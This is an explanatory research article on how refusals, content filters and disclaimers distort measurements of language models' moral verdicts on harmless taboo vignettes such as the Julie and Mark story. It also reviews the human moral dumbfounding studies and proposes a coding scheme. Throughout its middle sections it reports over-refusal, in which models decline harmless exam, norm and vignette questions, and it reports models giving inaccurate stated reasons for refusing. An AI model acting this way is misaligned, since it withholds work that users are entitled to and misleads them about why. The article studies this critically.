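# How refusals and content filters distort what language models appear to judge about sexual taboos

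## Taboo stories, moral verdicts and the problem of the missing answer

Moral psychologists often use vignettes, short stories that describe an act and end with a question about it. A harmless taboo vignette describes an act that most people find offensive, but in which nobody is harmed or pressured. Researchers first wrote these stories to study how people make moral judgments. They now also give them to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to see what judgments they produce.

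The best-known example is about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who decide to have sex one night on a summer trip through France. They use two forms of contraception, both enjoy it, and agree not to do it again, and keeping the secret brings them closer. If a researcher asks a language model whether this was OK, the model may reply that it cannot discuss sexual content involving relatives. Suppose the researcher's spreadsheet only allows "wrong" or "not wrong". Entering "wrong" records a condemnation the model never wrote, while leaving the cell empty excludes the reply from the percentage. Over a few thousand replies, that choice can decide whether the model looks severe or tolerant.

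The research on humans does not provide a fully settled standard for comparison, because psychologists have argued for two decades about what people's answers to the Julie and Mark story mean. Much of the argument is about how to code an answer when someone gives a verdict without a reason, or gives a reason and drops it under questioning.

### Where the stories came from

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt wrote several taboo vignettes for a doctoral project on culture and morality, and published results from them with Koller and Dias in 1993. In one, a woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. In another, a man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it. Well-off Philadelphians, including university students, did not condemn such acts as long as they saw no harm to another person. Poorer respondents did condemn them, especially in Brazil. *The curious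 tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports similar results from 26 University of Pennsylvania students who were given the flag story. Of these students, 27% called the act morally wrong and 4% thought the woman deserved punishment.

The story of the siblings Julie and Mark first appeared in a study that Haidt ran with Bjorklund and Murphy in 2000 and never published in a peer-reviewed journal. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, undergraduates at the University of Virginia heard three stories. One was about the siblings, one was about cannibalism, and one was the Heinz dilemma, in which a man steals to save his wife's life. The researchers also asked them to drink juice into which the experimenter had dipped a sterilized cockroach, and to sign away their souls. The researchers expected participants to weigh pros and cons in the Heinz dilemma, but to respond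 to everything else with a firm "no" that they would be unable to explain.

An interviewer then played devil's advocate. If a participant said that a child of siblings might have birth defects, the interviewer pointed to the contraception. If the participant said that the two would suffer emotionally, the interviewer pointed out that they had not. The share of participants who said that what Julie and Mark did was OK rose from 20% at the start to 32% at the end, so roughly two thirds still disapproved after the interviewer had countered their reasons. Haidt and colleagues named this moral dumbfounding, the "stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons". In an interview with the magazine The Believer, Haidt described some participants as flustered and others as "comfortably dumbfounded", saying with perfect composure that it was just wrong and they could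 not explain why.

In 2001 Haidt used the sibling story as the main example for a general theory, the social intuitionist model. The model holds that a quick feeling produces the judgment and that reasoning comes afterwards, mostly to persuade other people. The story's harmlessness matters because Western participants usually cite harm as their reason, and without it they should be left with only the intuition.

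Feelings accompany these judgments. Haidt and Hersh (2001), in *Sexual Morality*, interviewed American conservatives and liberals about homosexual sex, unusual forms of masturbation, and consensual incest between an adult brother and sister. Many participants defended their condemnations by citing their own shock, disgust and discomfort, and people who reported more negative feeling about an act also tended to rate it as more wrong. Conservatives condemned more than liberals overall, but the gap came mostly from the homosexual scenarios and nearly vanished for incest. The sibling story is therefore poorly suited to telling political groups apart, but useful for studying a taboo that both sides share. The correlation between feeling and judgment is equally consistent with disgust producing the verdict and with people feeling disgusted by what they already think is wrong.

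### How many people condemn Julie and Mark?

For nearly two decades the evidence for dumbfounding came from that one unpublished study of about thirty students. Later studies added evidence, but only from Western participants. To address this, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, translated the sibling story for students in China and gave it in English to Indian participants. Together with the American studies, their results give a rough human range for first reactions.

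| Study | Participants | How they answered | Judged the act wrong at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haidt, Bjorklund and Murphy (2000) | about 30 US students | interview | 80% |
| Royzman and colleagues, interview study | 28 undergraduates | OK or not OK | 75% |
| Royzman and colleagues, survey study | 53 undergraduates | OK or not OK | 68% |
| McHugh and colleagues, China | 42 students | seven-point scale with a neutral middle | 59.5% |
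| McHugh and colleagues, India | 181 participants | seven-point scale with a neutral middle | 63.5% |

The lower Asian figures don't necessarily show greater tolerance. Royzman's participants had to pick a side, but McHugh's scale had a midpoint, which 19% of the Chinese and 24% of the Indian participants chose. Later in the session, McHugh and colleagues removed the midpoint and offered three options: there is nothing wrong, it is wrong but I can't think of a reason, or it is wrong and I have a reason. This time 45% of the Chinese and 40% of the Indian participants chose "nothing wrong", although only 21% and 12% had started on the approving side of the scale. When the same people rated the act again, the number who gave neutral or approving answers exactly matched the number who had just chosen "nothing wrong" (19 in China and 72 in India). The totals don't show how each person answered,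 but the most likely explanation is that undecided people chose "nothing wrong", and so appeared to approve, when they had no neutral option.

These samples are all small, young or both, and most participants were students. As a benchmark for a language model, they support something like "a clear majority condemns", but not much more precision.

### Do readers believe that nobody was hurt?

Haidt's argument needs participants to accept the story as told. Royzman and colleagues suspected that they don't, and ran three studies to check.

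In the first, 24 undergraduates read the vignette and rated how believable they found its reassurances, from 0 to 100. They readily believed that the siblings would keep the secret (an average of 83). They doubted that the two would never do it again (37), and doubted even more that the relationship would come through undamaged (about 25) or that the night would have no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20). Every participant rated at least one of the four reassurances below 40.

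The second study was an interview similar to Haidt's, with 28 students and a printed list of possible reasons. Twenty-one said that the act was not OK. The experimenter then recited the counterargument, which ended by stipulating that no harm had occurred or would occur, and no participant who heard it changed their verdict. But the average number of listed reasons that a disapproving participant endorsed fell from about 2 to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 ticked the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. By Haidt's criteria, these people were dumbfounded. The interview had changed what they were willing to say, but their beliefs were about the same. When Royzman and colleagues asked at the end what they actually believed, all 21 still expected bad consequences for the siblings or the people around them. When the interviewer pointed out the mismatch, most explained that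 they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

For the third study, Royzman and colleagues spread the questions over a semester so that answering one would not influence the next answer. Of 53 students, 68% called the act not OK. Only 14 of the 53 both accepted that the siblings had come to no harm and agreed that breaking a moral norm is wrong only when it harms somebody. Four of those 14 had condemned the act, and the researchers interviewed them. One withdrew the verdict, another withdrew the principle, and a third explained that by "not OK" he had meant only that society disapproves, though he personally did not. That left one student of the 53 who condemned the act, had no reason to by his own standards, and would not change his mind. Disgust also lost its predictive power in this study once the analysis accounted for whether a student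 believed the relationship would survive.

Other psychologists have since proposed that people condemn the act because it was risky, a reason that holds even for a reader who believes every word of the story. People still blame a drunk driver who gets home safely, because it could easily have gone otherwise. Julie and Mark could not have known that their night would end well. In experiments published in 2019, the psychologists tested this idea on American online participants, making Julie and Mark first cousins so that the ratings would not cluster at the severe end. Among 238 people, those who thought harm more likely also rated the act as more wrong, with a correlation of 0.64. A second sample of 205 produced nearly the same correlation, 0.61, but in that sample disgust, perceived risk and wrongness all rose and fell together, so correlations alone could not show whether disgust or perceived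 risk explained the wrongness ratings.

The last experiment in the series therefore varied whether participants were prompted to think about risk. Half read three ways the night could have gone badly: the contraception failing, the relationship suffering, or family and friends finding out. The other half read three neutral alternatives, such as a trip to Switzerland instead of France. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated the cousins' act at 5.04 and the second at 4.57. The effect was small and barely statistically significant, and the story involved cousins, not siblings. The result shows that thinking about risk can make the verdict harsher, but not that risk explains most of the condemnation, since participants who read the neutral alternatives also condemned the act.

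McHugh and colleagues are not convinced that dumbfounding is an artifact. They argue that people readily endorse a reason when offered one, so an endorsement is poor evidence that they already had that reason. By their estimate, Royzman's criteria had a false exclusion rate of 50%, meaning that they excluded many people who were in fact dumbfounded, while their own stricter criteria kept that rate under 10%. Even when they counted only people who openly admitted having no reason, they classed 17% of their Chinese and 18% of their Indian participants as dumbfounded by the sibling story.

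Estimates of how many people are dumbfounded by Julie and Mark range from 2% to 68%, the figure Royzman and colleagues derive from Haidt's data. The share who condemn the couple at first varies far less, from about 60% to 80%. Most of the spread in the dumbfounding estimates seems to come from researchers' decisions about which answers to take at face value. The critics have also seriously weakened one common use of the story. A "wrong" from a human reader or a language model may reflect a sense that incest is degrading, a prediction that somebody will get hurt, or a judgment that it was reckless to try, and the word alone doesn't show which.

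### A standard set of short vignettes

A result from a single story, such as the sibling story of Julie and Mark, may depend on that story's details. Many researchers now use the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a set of 132 one-sentence scenarios that psychologists published in 2015. The set is based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. Sanctity, also called purity, covers concerns about degradation and contamination. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* notes that researchers put the sibling story in this category because its text rules out harm.

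Each scenario begins with "You see" and runs to about 15 words. Participants rate how wrong the behavior is on a five-point scale from "not at all wrong" (0) to "extremely wrong" (4). They then choose the main reason why it is wrong, or say that it isn't. About 30 people rated each scenario, and the developers kept it only if at least 60% of them picked the intended foundation and fewer than 20% picked any one of the others. Sanctity violations were rated the most wrong, averaging 2.8. Loyalty violations averaged 2.0, and control scenarios showing merely odd behavior, such as drinking a whole cup of coffee with a spoon, averaged 0.2.

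Several of the sanctity items are sexual, and they vary a good deal in how much they bother people:

| What the scenario describes | Average wrongness (0 to 4) | Raters who said it was not wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A man in a bar watching bestiality on his phone | 3.3 | 0% |
| A man having sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it | 3.0 | 6% |
| Two first cousins marrying | 2.7 | 16% |
| A single man ordering a sex doll that resembles his secretary | 1.5 | 26% |

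These sentences do less to rule out harm than the sibling story does. None of them states that everyone consented or that nobody minded, and the other customers in the bar might well mind. Only some of these taboo vignettes therefore pass as harmless. Anyone comparing averages across papers also has to check the scoring. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, for example, used 21 of the vignettes in Polish translation and scored the same five steps from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4, which raises every average by one point.

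Human studies have missing answers too, but a rating scale makes them easy to overlook because it has no option for "I would rather not discuss this". People who feel that way may skip the item, quit the survey or never see the question. When McHugh and colleagues studied a mostly Middle Eastern and North African sample, they replaced the incest and cannibalism stories with milder ones because the originals might offend participants, so answers about the original stories were missing before any data was collected.

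### What can come back in place of a verdict

A language model usually answers in free text, even when asked for a number, so a missing answer takes the form of sentences that someone has to classify. Classification starts from the verdict, a statement about whether the act in the vignette is morally wrong, or how wrong it is. Both "They did nothing wrong" and a bare 4 on the five-step scale are verdicts. The condemnation rate is the share of replies whose verdict is that the act is wrong.

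A refusal is a reply in which the model itself declines to answer, such as "I can't help with that." A blocked reply can look much the same to the researcher, but it occurs when a filter outside the model stops the question or cuts off the answer. The researcher then receives an error code, an empty field or half a sentence. The model may have been partway through a clear verdict, or it may never have received the story.

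Disclaimers are harder to sort because a reply can contain both a disclaimer and a verdict. A disclaimer is stock cautionary or moral text, such as a reminder that incest is illegal in many places or a suggestion to talk to a counselor. Some replies go on to judge the act, and others stop at the disclaimer. A statement about the law, or about what most people think, is not yet a verdict on Julie and Mark. The human data contained the same ambiguity. A student in Royzman's study ticked "not OK" to report society's view, and an interviewer learned this only by going back and asking him.

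Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. Refusing to answer a question about Julie and Mark is a strong candidate, since the characters are consenting adults, the story has been in the psychology literature for 25 years, and an opinion on it wouldn't help anyone cause harm. Calling a reply an over-refusal criticizes the refusal but doesn't show which verdict the model would have given. The broader term "non-answer" covers every reply without a usable verdict, including evasive replies and those in the wrong format.

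A refusal and moral dumbfounding both leave an answer incomplete, but different parts are missing. Haidt's participants gave a verdict and could not supply the reason, whereas a model that declines may give a reason at some length, usually about what it is allowed to discuss, without reaching a verdict. A researcher who codes that reply as "wrong" is adding a verdict the model did not give.

People also describe models as uncomfortable with sexual topics. Here, a model's "discomfort" means its unwillingness to discuss a topic, without assuming that the model feels anything. In the human studies, Haidt and Hersh's participants talked about their disgust, and Royzman's students rated theirs on a five-point scale. A model's refusal to discuss Julie and Mark provides no comparable measure of disgust.

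## Why a sexual taboo story triggers a refusal or a filter

Suppose a researcher sends the story of Julie and Mark to a commercial language model and asks whether the siblings did anything wrong. The request usually goes through an API, which lets the researcher's program send thousands of prompts and store the replies. Three things can prevent an answer. A filter may block the prompt before it reaches the model, the model may decline because of its training, or a filter may block the reply before it reaches the researcher. Providers combine these checks differently and publish few technical details, so researchers often have to guess from the form of a reply which one prevented the answer.

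### Three places where the answer can stop

The filter on the prompt is usually a classifier, a separate model that sorts text into categories. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, uses classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, with four levels of severity. When a prompt exceeds the allowed level, Microsoft blocks the request and returns an error that names the category. If it blocked the Julie and Mark story, the error would probably name the "sexual" category, and the language model would give no verdict on the story.

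Other companies' errors are harder to interpret. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia articles. GPT-5 sometimes returned error code 400 with a message that OpenAI had limited access to the content for safety reasons, although OpenAI's API documentation did not list this error. DeepSeek returned the same code with the words "Content Exists Risk" and labeled the request invalid, although the request was correctly formatted. Programmers normally take code 400 to mean they sent a faulty request. A script that discards these errors as technical faults will leave blocked replies out of the count of non-answers.

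If the story gets past the first filter, the model writes a reply. The API returns it as ordinary text whether or not it contains a verdict, so the researcher's program receives a written refusal in the same form as an answer. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, all of GPT-4.1's refusals came as ordinary sentences rather than error codes.

The last check is on the reply. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, a model stops writing either because it has reached a natural end or because a filter has blocked the text. Azure can return a success code even when its filter has cut the reply off, and only a separate field, the finish reason, shows the cut. When Azure sends a reply piece by piece, that signal can arrive about 1,000 characters after the passage that triggered the filter. A complete verdict on Julie and Mark easily fits in that space, so the researcher may receive a usable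 answer marked as blocked, and needs a rule for such cases before collecting the data.

| Where the answer stops | What the check or the model works on | What the researcher may receive |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the prompt | The story and the question | An error code, sometimes with a category such as "sexual", or an empty reply |
| The model itself | The story and the question | Ordinary text containing a refusal, a disclaimer, a verdict or a mixture |
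| Filter on the reply | The text the model has written so far | An empty or cut-off reply, usually with a stop code |

These signs don't always identify the stage. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave medical questions to a model that Anthropic released in June 2026. They counted 305 refusals on one set of specialist exam questions. 266 came back with no text and the stop reason "refusal", which suggests that something blocked them before the model wrote anything. The other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning but still ended in a block. If an outside filter caused these stops, the stop reason's name is misleading, because the filter blocked the replies.

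The same model can also behave differently on a website and through an API. Earlier research suggests that the ChatGPT website runs both the user's prompt and the model's output through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that scores text for sexual content, violence, self-harm and other categories. Developers who use the API can call this endpoint separately from the model, so Dai and colleagues estimated what a ChatGPT user would see by querying both and counting an article as refused if either one rejected it. A condemnation rate measured through the API may therefore not match what people see when they enter the same story on the website.

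### Which blocks can a researcher switch off?

Google's Gemini models have two layers of protection. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, the first covers severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. It applies to every prompt and reply, and nobody outside Google can disable it. The second is a set of filters that developers can adjust, including one for sexually explicit content. These filters are off by default, according to Google's *Safety settings*. Azure's default policies include a filter for sexual content, which customers can configure. Under default settings, the same vignette could therefore pass through Gemini but be blocked by Azure, even if the two underlying models would have given the same verdict.

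A moral question about consenting adult siblings does not seem to fall under a fixed prohibition in the published categories. Google's permanent blocks on sexual material concern children, and Julie and Mark are adults. Google's adjustable category covers sexually explicit material, but the story mentions sex without describing it. Dai and colleagues summarize OpenAI's policies as prohibiting sexual or exploitative material, including content that involves minors. A request for an opinion about Julie and Mark would not easily fit that category.

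A classifier works from the wording, however, and it can be badly wrong. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a developer describes how Azure blocked a French instruction telling a chatbot to ask new users whether they preferred the formal or informal word for "you". Azure labeled the instruction sexual content of medium severity. This single complaint gives no error rate, but if a question about French pronouns can trigger the sexual filter, a story about incest certainly could.

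A filter can also mislabel the topic of what it blocks. In the Wikipedia tests, OpenAI's moderation endpoint applied the label "violence" to 81.5% of the content it flagged, including an article about sexual misconduct allegations against the music producer Sean Combs and a passage about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. Counting only blocks labeled "sexual" may therefore miss some of the blocks on sexual stories.

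Filters have removed entire conditions from published results. *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested six models, including Google's older PaLM-2, on medical exam questions. In two conditions, the researchers added worked examples to the prompt, and PaLM-2 gave no response to 94.4% and 99.5% of the questions. They attributed this to safety filters that reacted to requests for medical advice, and reported no PaLM-2 scores for those conditions. That many missing answers are hard to overlook, but a filter that removed only the most offensive stories from a set of taboo vignettes would be much easier to miss.

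### How training joins condemnation to refusal

Even with every adjustable filter off, a model may refuse because of how its developers trained it. They first train it to predict text and then fine-tune it on examples of good replies, including replies that turn down harmful requests. Many of these refusals include a moral judgment.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, examined a public dataset of such replies. Of 2,163 replies, 1,922 (89%) began with a refusal and then explained it. One training prompt is a request for a depiction of sex with a chicken. The reply opens with an apology for being unable to help with inappropriate or illegal activities, then describes sex with animals as illegal, unethical, and a form of abuse that harms the animal.

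The refusal and the condemnation both make sense here because the user has asked for sexual material involving an animal. With Haidt's chicken vignette, the researcher asks for a moral judgment instead, and the chicken is already dead. But a model that has learned to produce the apology and the condemnation together might respond to Haidt's story in the same way, and even mention harm to the chicken. The reply would then contain a refusal and something resembling a verdict, both carried over from training on a different kind of request.

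Kim and Kim tested what happens when the refusal statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") is separated from the rationale, the explanation of what is wrong with the request. They did not test moral vignettes. They started with four fairly small open base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and trained copies of each on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. The safety prompts were the same for every copy, but they trained some copies on the full reply, some on only the refusal statement, and some on only the rationale.

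To measure over-refusal, they used XSTest, a test set that Röttger and colleagues published in 2024. It contains harmless questions that share words with harmful ones. "How do I terminate a C program?" is the kind of question that a model may refuse if it has learned to react to words for killing. Researchers have since produced other resources for the same problem, such as OR-Bench in 2024 and FalseReject in 2025. XSTest remains in use, and on its harmless questions the four models gave these results:

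| Model | Answered after training on the full reply | Refusal statement only | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 48% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% | 56% | 75% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44% | 50% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 31% | 65% |

In every model, dropping the refusal statement raised the answer rate on harmless questions by at least 24 percentage points. The models did not become much more likely to help with harmful requests, as no version complied with more than 6% of the prompts in either of two harmful test sets. The length of the training replies doesn't explain the gain. When Kim and Kim cut the rationales to one sentence, about as long as the refusal statements, the models still answered far more harmless questions than the copies trained on refusal statements.

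Llama also answered fewer of the harmless questions when the refusal came first in its training replies (39%) than when it came last (60%). When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale in the training data, Llama's score fell from 71% to 44%, even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Its score reached 55% when they used 15 different refusal statements instead of one. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from repeating the same opening. If every harmful prompt in training leads to the same first words, the model can learn to produce them whenever a prompt looks similar, and the rest of the reply follows from there.

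### Harmless questions with alarming words

Kim and Kim looked for this effect in single words. They chose *drug*, *kill*, *money*, *steal* and *shoot*, and trained a separate copy of Llama for each one. In each copy's training data, the refusal statement appeared only in the roughly 51 replies to prompts containing that word. Kim and Kim then asked 50 harmless questions for each word. The copy trained without refusal statements answered 88% of the *shoot* questions, while the copy with refusals attached to *shoot* answered 72%. The share fell from 64% to 52% for *steal* and from 82% to 76% for *kill*.

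The effect also spread beyond the chosen word. The share of *money* questions answered fell from 60% to 42% in the four copies with refusals attached to other words, and to 36% in the *money* copy. None of the five words was sexual, so the experiment didn't measure the effect for words such as "incest" or "sex". It does support a general explanation of how a harmless vignette could trigger a refusal, because about fifty training examples were enough to make a model less willing to answer harmless questions that shared a word with them.

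Kim and Kim also tested which words in a harmless question most influenced the start of the reply, by removing one word at a time and recording how much the model's uncertainty about its first word changed. For the Llama copy trained on full replies, risky-looking words had the most influence in 48 of 79 XSTest questions, and words that carried the question's meaning did in only 7. For the copy trained on rationales, words that carried the meaning had the most influence in 78 of the 79.

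Training on rationales might not make a model's moral verdicts more trustworthy. The rationale in the chicken example still describes the act as unethical. A model trained only on such rationales might answer more taboo vignettes and condemn the act in most of them, because it has learned the condemnation without the apology. Its condemnation rate could then rise as its refusal rate fell. Kim and Kim measured whether models answered harmless questions, not how they judged the acts, so their results don't show whether this would happen.

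Commercial models go through longer training that their developers don't publish, and the results vary so widely that the refusal rate of one company's model is a poor guide to another's. Mistral's own instruction-trained version of its 7B model, for example, complied with about 70% of the harmful prompts in one test set.

### Do sexual topics draw more refusals?

Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, come close to the situation of a taboo vignette. They gave 11 models 400 rules of thumb about social and moral behavior, such as "It is good to be patient", and asked what share of people would probably agree. The models chose from five options, from under 1% to over 90%. Each model saw every rule in three prompt formats, which gave 1,200 replies per model. The researchers had set Gemini's adjustable filters to block nothing. The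 tests date from August 2024, and the models' refusals were very uneven:

| Model | Options only | Options with descriptions | Descriptions in a table | Refusals in 1,200 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 11 | 8 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 9 | 8 | 7 | 24 |
| Arctic | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The other seven models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The seven models without refusals included GPT-4o, both Gemini models and Llama-3.1-70B, which is from the same family as the two models that refused most. Refusals also depended on how the prompt was written. The smallest Llama model refused 20 rules in the plainest format and 8 when the options came in a table.

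Galarnyk and colleagues list all nine rules that Llama-3.1-405B refused in the plainest format. Six involved sex or nudity, and the other three concerned suicidal thoughts, a racial slur and abortion. One of the six was "It's normal for married couples to have sexual relations". The model's stated reason for refusing was that its answer could facilitate sexual activity with minors, although neither the rule nor the question mentioned minors. For the rule that it is wrong to have weird sexual fantasies, the stated reason was a risk of discrimination. Given replies like these, a model could plausibly treat two adult siblings as a child-safety problem.

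The refused rules also took opposite moral positions. One approved of having sex on camera, and another condemned unusual sexual fantasies. If the model had refused out of disapproval of sex, it should have responded to the rule that condemned the fantasies. The topic probably triggered the refusals, whichever position the rule took. This fits a reluctance to discuss sex better than a strict moral view of it, but nine replies from one model are thin evidence, and the models were estimating public agreement, not giving their own verdicts.

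A few refusals can greatly affect a model's score. Galarnyk and colleagues measured the distance between a model's choice and the most common human choice on a scale from 0 to 4, and gave every refusal a 4. If most people chose the middle option, an answer could be at most 2 away, so a refusal counted as worse than any possible answer. In the plainest format, Llama-3.1-8B refused 9 of the 100 rules taken from an online confessions forum. Those refusals contributed 0.36 to its average distance of 0.77 on that set, nearly half of its apparent disagreement with people.

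*There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a much larger study by Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, compares sexual content with other sensitive topics. The researchers sent 1,118 sensitive statements and questions in 13 languages to 15 models, querying the online ones from up to 12 countries, and collected more than 700,000 replies. They distinguished hard moderation, a complete refusal or an empty reply, from soft moderation, in which the model responds but avoids part of the request, adds heavy disclaimers or raises ethical objections.

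Sexual content had the highest rate of hard moderation, at 21.8%, compared with 8.5% for hate speech. Soft moderation affected 41.0% of the replies on sexual content, including most of the hard refusals. In total, 42.5% of these replies counted as moderated, about half of them outright refusals. Hate speech had a higher total, 52.8%, because models usually objected to hateful statements instead of refusing to respond. Politics (17.1%) and religion (13.3%) had much lower rates.

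These figures are good evidence that models refused sexual prompts more often than other sensitive prompts in the study, but they can't be used to predict how often models would refuse the Julie and Mark story. The researchers chose statements they thought likely to trigger moderation, and the sexual set included a question about where to find prostitutes in Cuba. A model may refuse that question because answering could help someone break the law, which isn't a concern with a story about two fictional siblings. Rates also varied widely between models. For the sexual statements written for Germany, Claude 3.5 Haiku's moderation rate was 54.4% and GPT-4.1's was 6.9%.

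Soft moderation is a particularly bad measure for moral research because it includes moral disagreement. One statement in the study described gay people as a burden to society. Gemini 2.0 Flash strongly disagreed and said that all people deserve respect. Lipphardt and colleagues counted this reply as soft moderation because the model had not engaged with the user's hateful opinion on its own terms, but a study of moral judgment would count it as a clear verdict. Ethical objections were the most common type of soft moderation, so an unknown share of the 41% for sexual content may be moral verdicts.

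The rate also depends on the classifier. Across all topics, the study's custom classifier labeled 53.9% of replies as soft moderation, while Gemini and ChatGPT, used as judges, labeled 15.7% and 16.7%. Two people reviewed more than 12,000 classifications and judged the custom classifier correct 91% of the time. This supports its accuracy under the researchers' definition, but a moral psychologist would need a different definition before using the numbers.

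Moderated replies were also shorter, with a median of 398 characters against 906 for the others, and they arrived in 3.3 seconds instead of 6.0. Lipphardt and colleagues took this as a sign of filtering at an early stage. But the model could equally have refused on its own, since a refusal takes fewer words and therefore less time to write. A quick, short reply does not show that an outside filter was responsible.

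### Refusals that come and go

Whether a model refuses can also depend on the date. Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman, a public system that asks models every two weeks to repeat the same 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues and records which pages they refuse. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of requests overall and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. This drop matched OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 would refuse less.

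Other changes were unannounced. In the week of September 2, 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20%. The increase came from two pages, one on the history of abortion and one on medical abortion, and the stated reasons were dangerous procedural details and medical instructions. About a week later, GPT-4.1's refusal rate in the same category reached 30%. The Texas legislature was passing a bill against abortion medication at the time, but Dai and colleagues had no evidence that OpenAI was responding to it.

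They checked whether the increase was just chance. In 100 further attempts with the page "Abortion", GPT-4.1 refused explicitly 88 times and failed to repeat the text in the other 12. It refused the history page all 100 times, and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. The model had not refused the page on anti-abortion movements in the regular rounds, with one attempt per page, but it did so in 75 of the 100 new attempts. The same could happen with a sexual vignette, so a single reply doesn't establish whether a model will discuss the story.

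The reasons models gave for refusing were not reliable either. GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as the reason in 69.8% of its refusals, including one for a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet it repeated longer pages more than 380 times. If a model declines to judge Julie and Mark and gives as its reason that incest is illegal or the topic is sensitive, that reason may be a stock phrase that has little to do with what triggered the refusal.

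Despite the low rates for GPT-5, 2026 tests of Claude Fable 5 suggest that refusals are not a fading problem. Okonkwo and colleagues tested the model on eight sets of biomedical questions and found substantial refusal rates on six. It refused 8.0% of specialist questions with images, 12.4% of specialist questions in text, 17.4% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 20.0% of questions about research abstracts and 41.5% of questions about tissue images. On a test of rare disease diagnosis, it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases (99.4%). Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused none of those cases, and at most 0.4% of the questions in the other text sets.

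On the licensing-style questions, Fable 5 scored 79.7% when refusals counted as wrong answers, the lowest of the four models. It scored 96.6% on the questions it answered, slightly above the other models' overall scores. Difficulty doesn't explain most of the gap, since all three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 missed or refused. The refusals were concentrated in basic science, with preclinical questions making up 92.3% of the refused questions but only 45.1% of the answered ones.

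None of these questions was about sexual morality, so the percentages can't be applied to taboo vignettes. The pattern is still relevant, because the refused questions seem to have been harmless. Anthropic describes Fable 5's biology and chemistry safeguard as a classifier for content that could help someone cause harm, such as the design of a pathogen. The refused questions included standard exam material on anatomy, physiology and pharmacology. Okonkwo and colleagues could not tell from outside whether that classifier caused the refusals. When they reran the 1,115 refused rare disease cases with a more neutral prompt, which left out the instruction to act as a clinical decision support system, 1,011 still got no answer.

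## Telling a refusal, a disclaimer and a verdict apart

A researcher who has collected a few thousand replies about Julie and Mark still has to classify each one. In one workable scheme, a coder records whether a filter blocked the reply, whether the model declined to answer, and whether the reply states a verdict on what the siblings did. The coder answers all three questions for every reply because a yes to one doesn't settle the others.

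The error code or the finish reason usually answers the question about filters, so the coder doesn't have to read the reply for that. The other two questions need a reader. The verdict also has more than two possible values, since a reply can call the act wrong, call it not wrong, or do neither. Here is how the scheme sorts six invented replies:

| Invented reply | Did a filter block it? | Does the model decline? | Verdict on the act | Class |
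|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't discuss this." | No | Yes | None | Refusal |
| "This is a sensitive topic, and people feel strongly about it." | No | No | None | Disclaimer only |
| "Incest is illegal in many places." | No | No | None | Disclaimer only |
| "It was wrong, though no one was harmed." | No | No | Wrong | Verdict |
| "I won't discuss this story, because incest is always wrong." | No | Yes | Wrong | Refusal with a verdict |
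| "They did nothing wrong. Both were adults and" (the text breaks off, with a filter's stop code) | Yes | No | Not wrong | Blocked reply with a verdict |

A single label per reply, though simpler, would lose information in the last two rows. The coder would have to choose between "refusal" and "wrong" for the fifth reply, which contains both. Discarding every reply affected by a filter would also remove the sixth, which contains a clear "not wrong". If a blocked reply is empty, the coder can only enter "unknown" for the other two questions, because nobody can tell what the model would have written.

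### Replies that are hard to place

Coders are likely to disagree about how to code "Incest is illegal in many places". If a person gave that as their whole answer to whether Julie and Mark did anything wrong, most listeners would take it as a yes. But a model can open with the same sentence and then conclude that they did nothing wrong. It is safer to code a bare legal statement as no verdict and tag it, so that anyone who reads it as a condemnation can redo the count.

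A moral word can also describe the conversation rather than the act. In "It would be inappropriate for me to comment", "inappropriate" refers to commenting and is not a judgment of what Julie and Mark did, whereas in "What they did was inappropriate" it refers to the act. The coder therefore has to check what the moral word describes.

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested 28 models on 1,367 short scenarios, none of them about taboos, with two possible actions each. In 680 of the scenarios neither action was clearly better, as when a terminally ill mother asks for help to die, and some models declined to choose. Several wrote "I cannot answer this question." Anthropic's Claude v1.3 wrote "Your question prompts me to give an unethical answer." Here "unethical" describes the answer Claude would have had to give. The reply doesn't say which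 action is worse, so it contains no verdict, although a search for moral words would find one.

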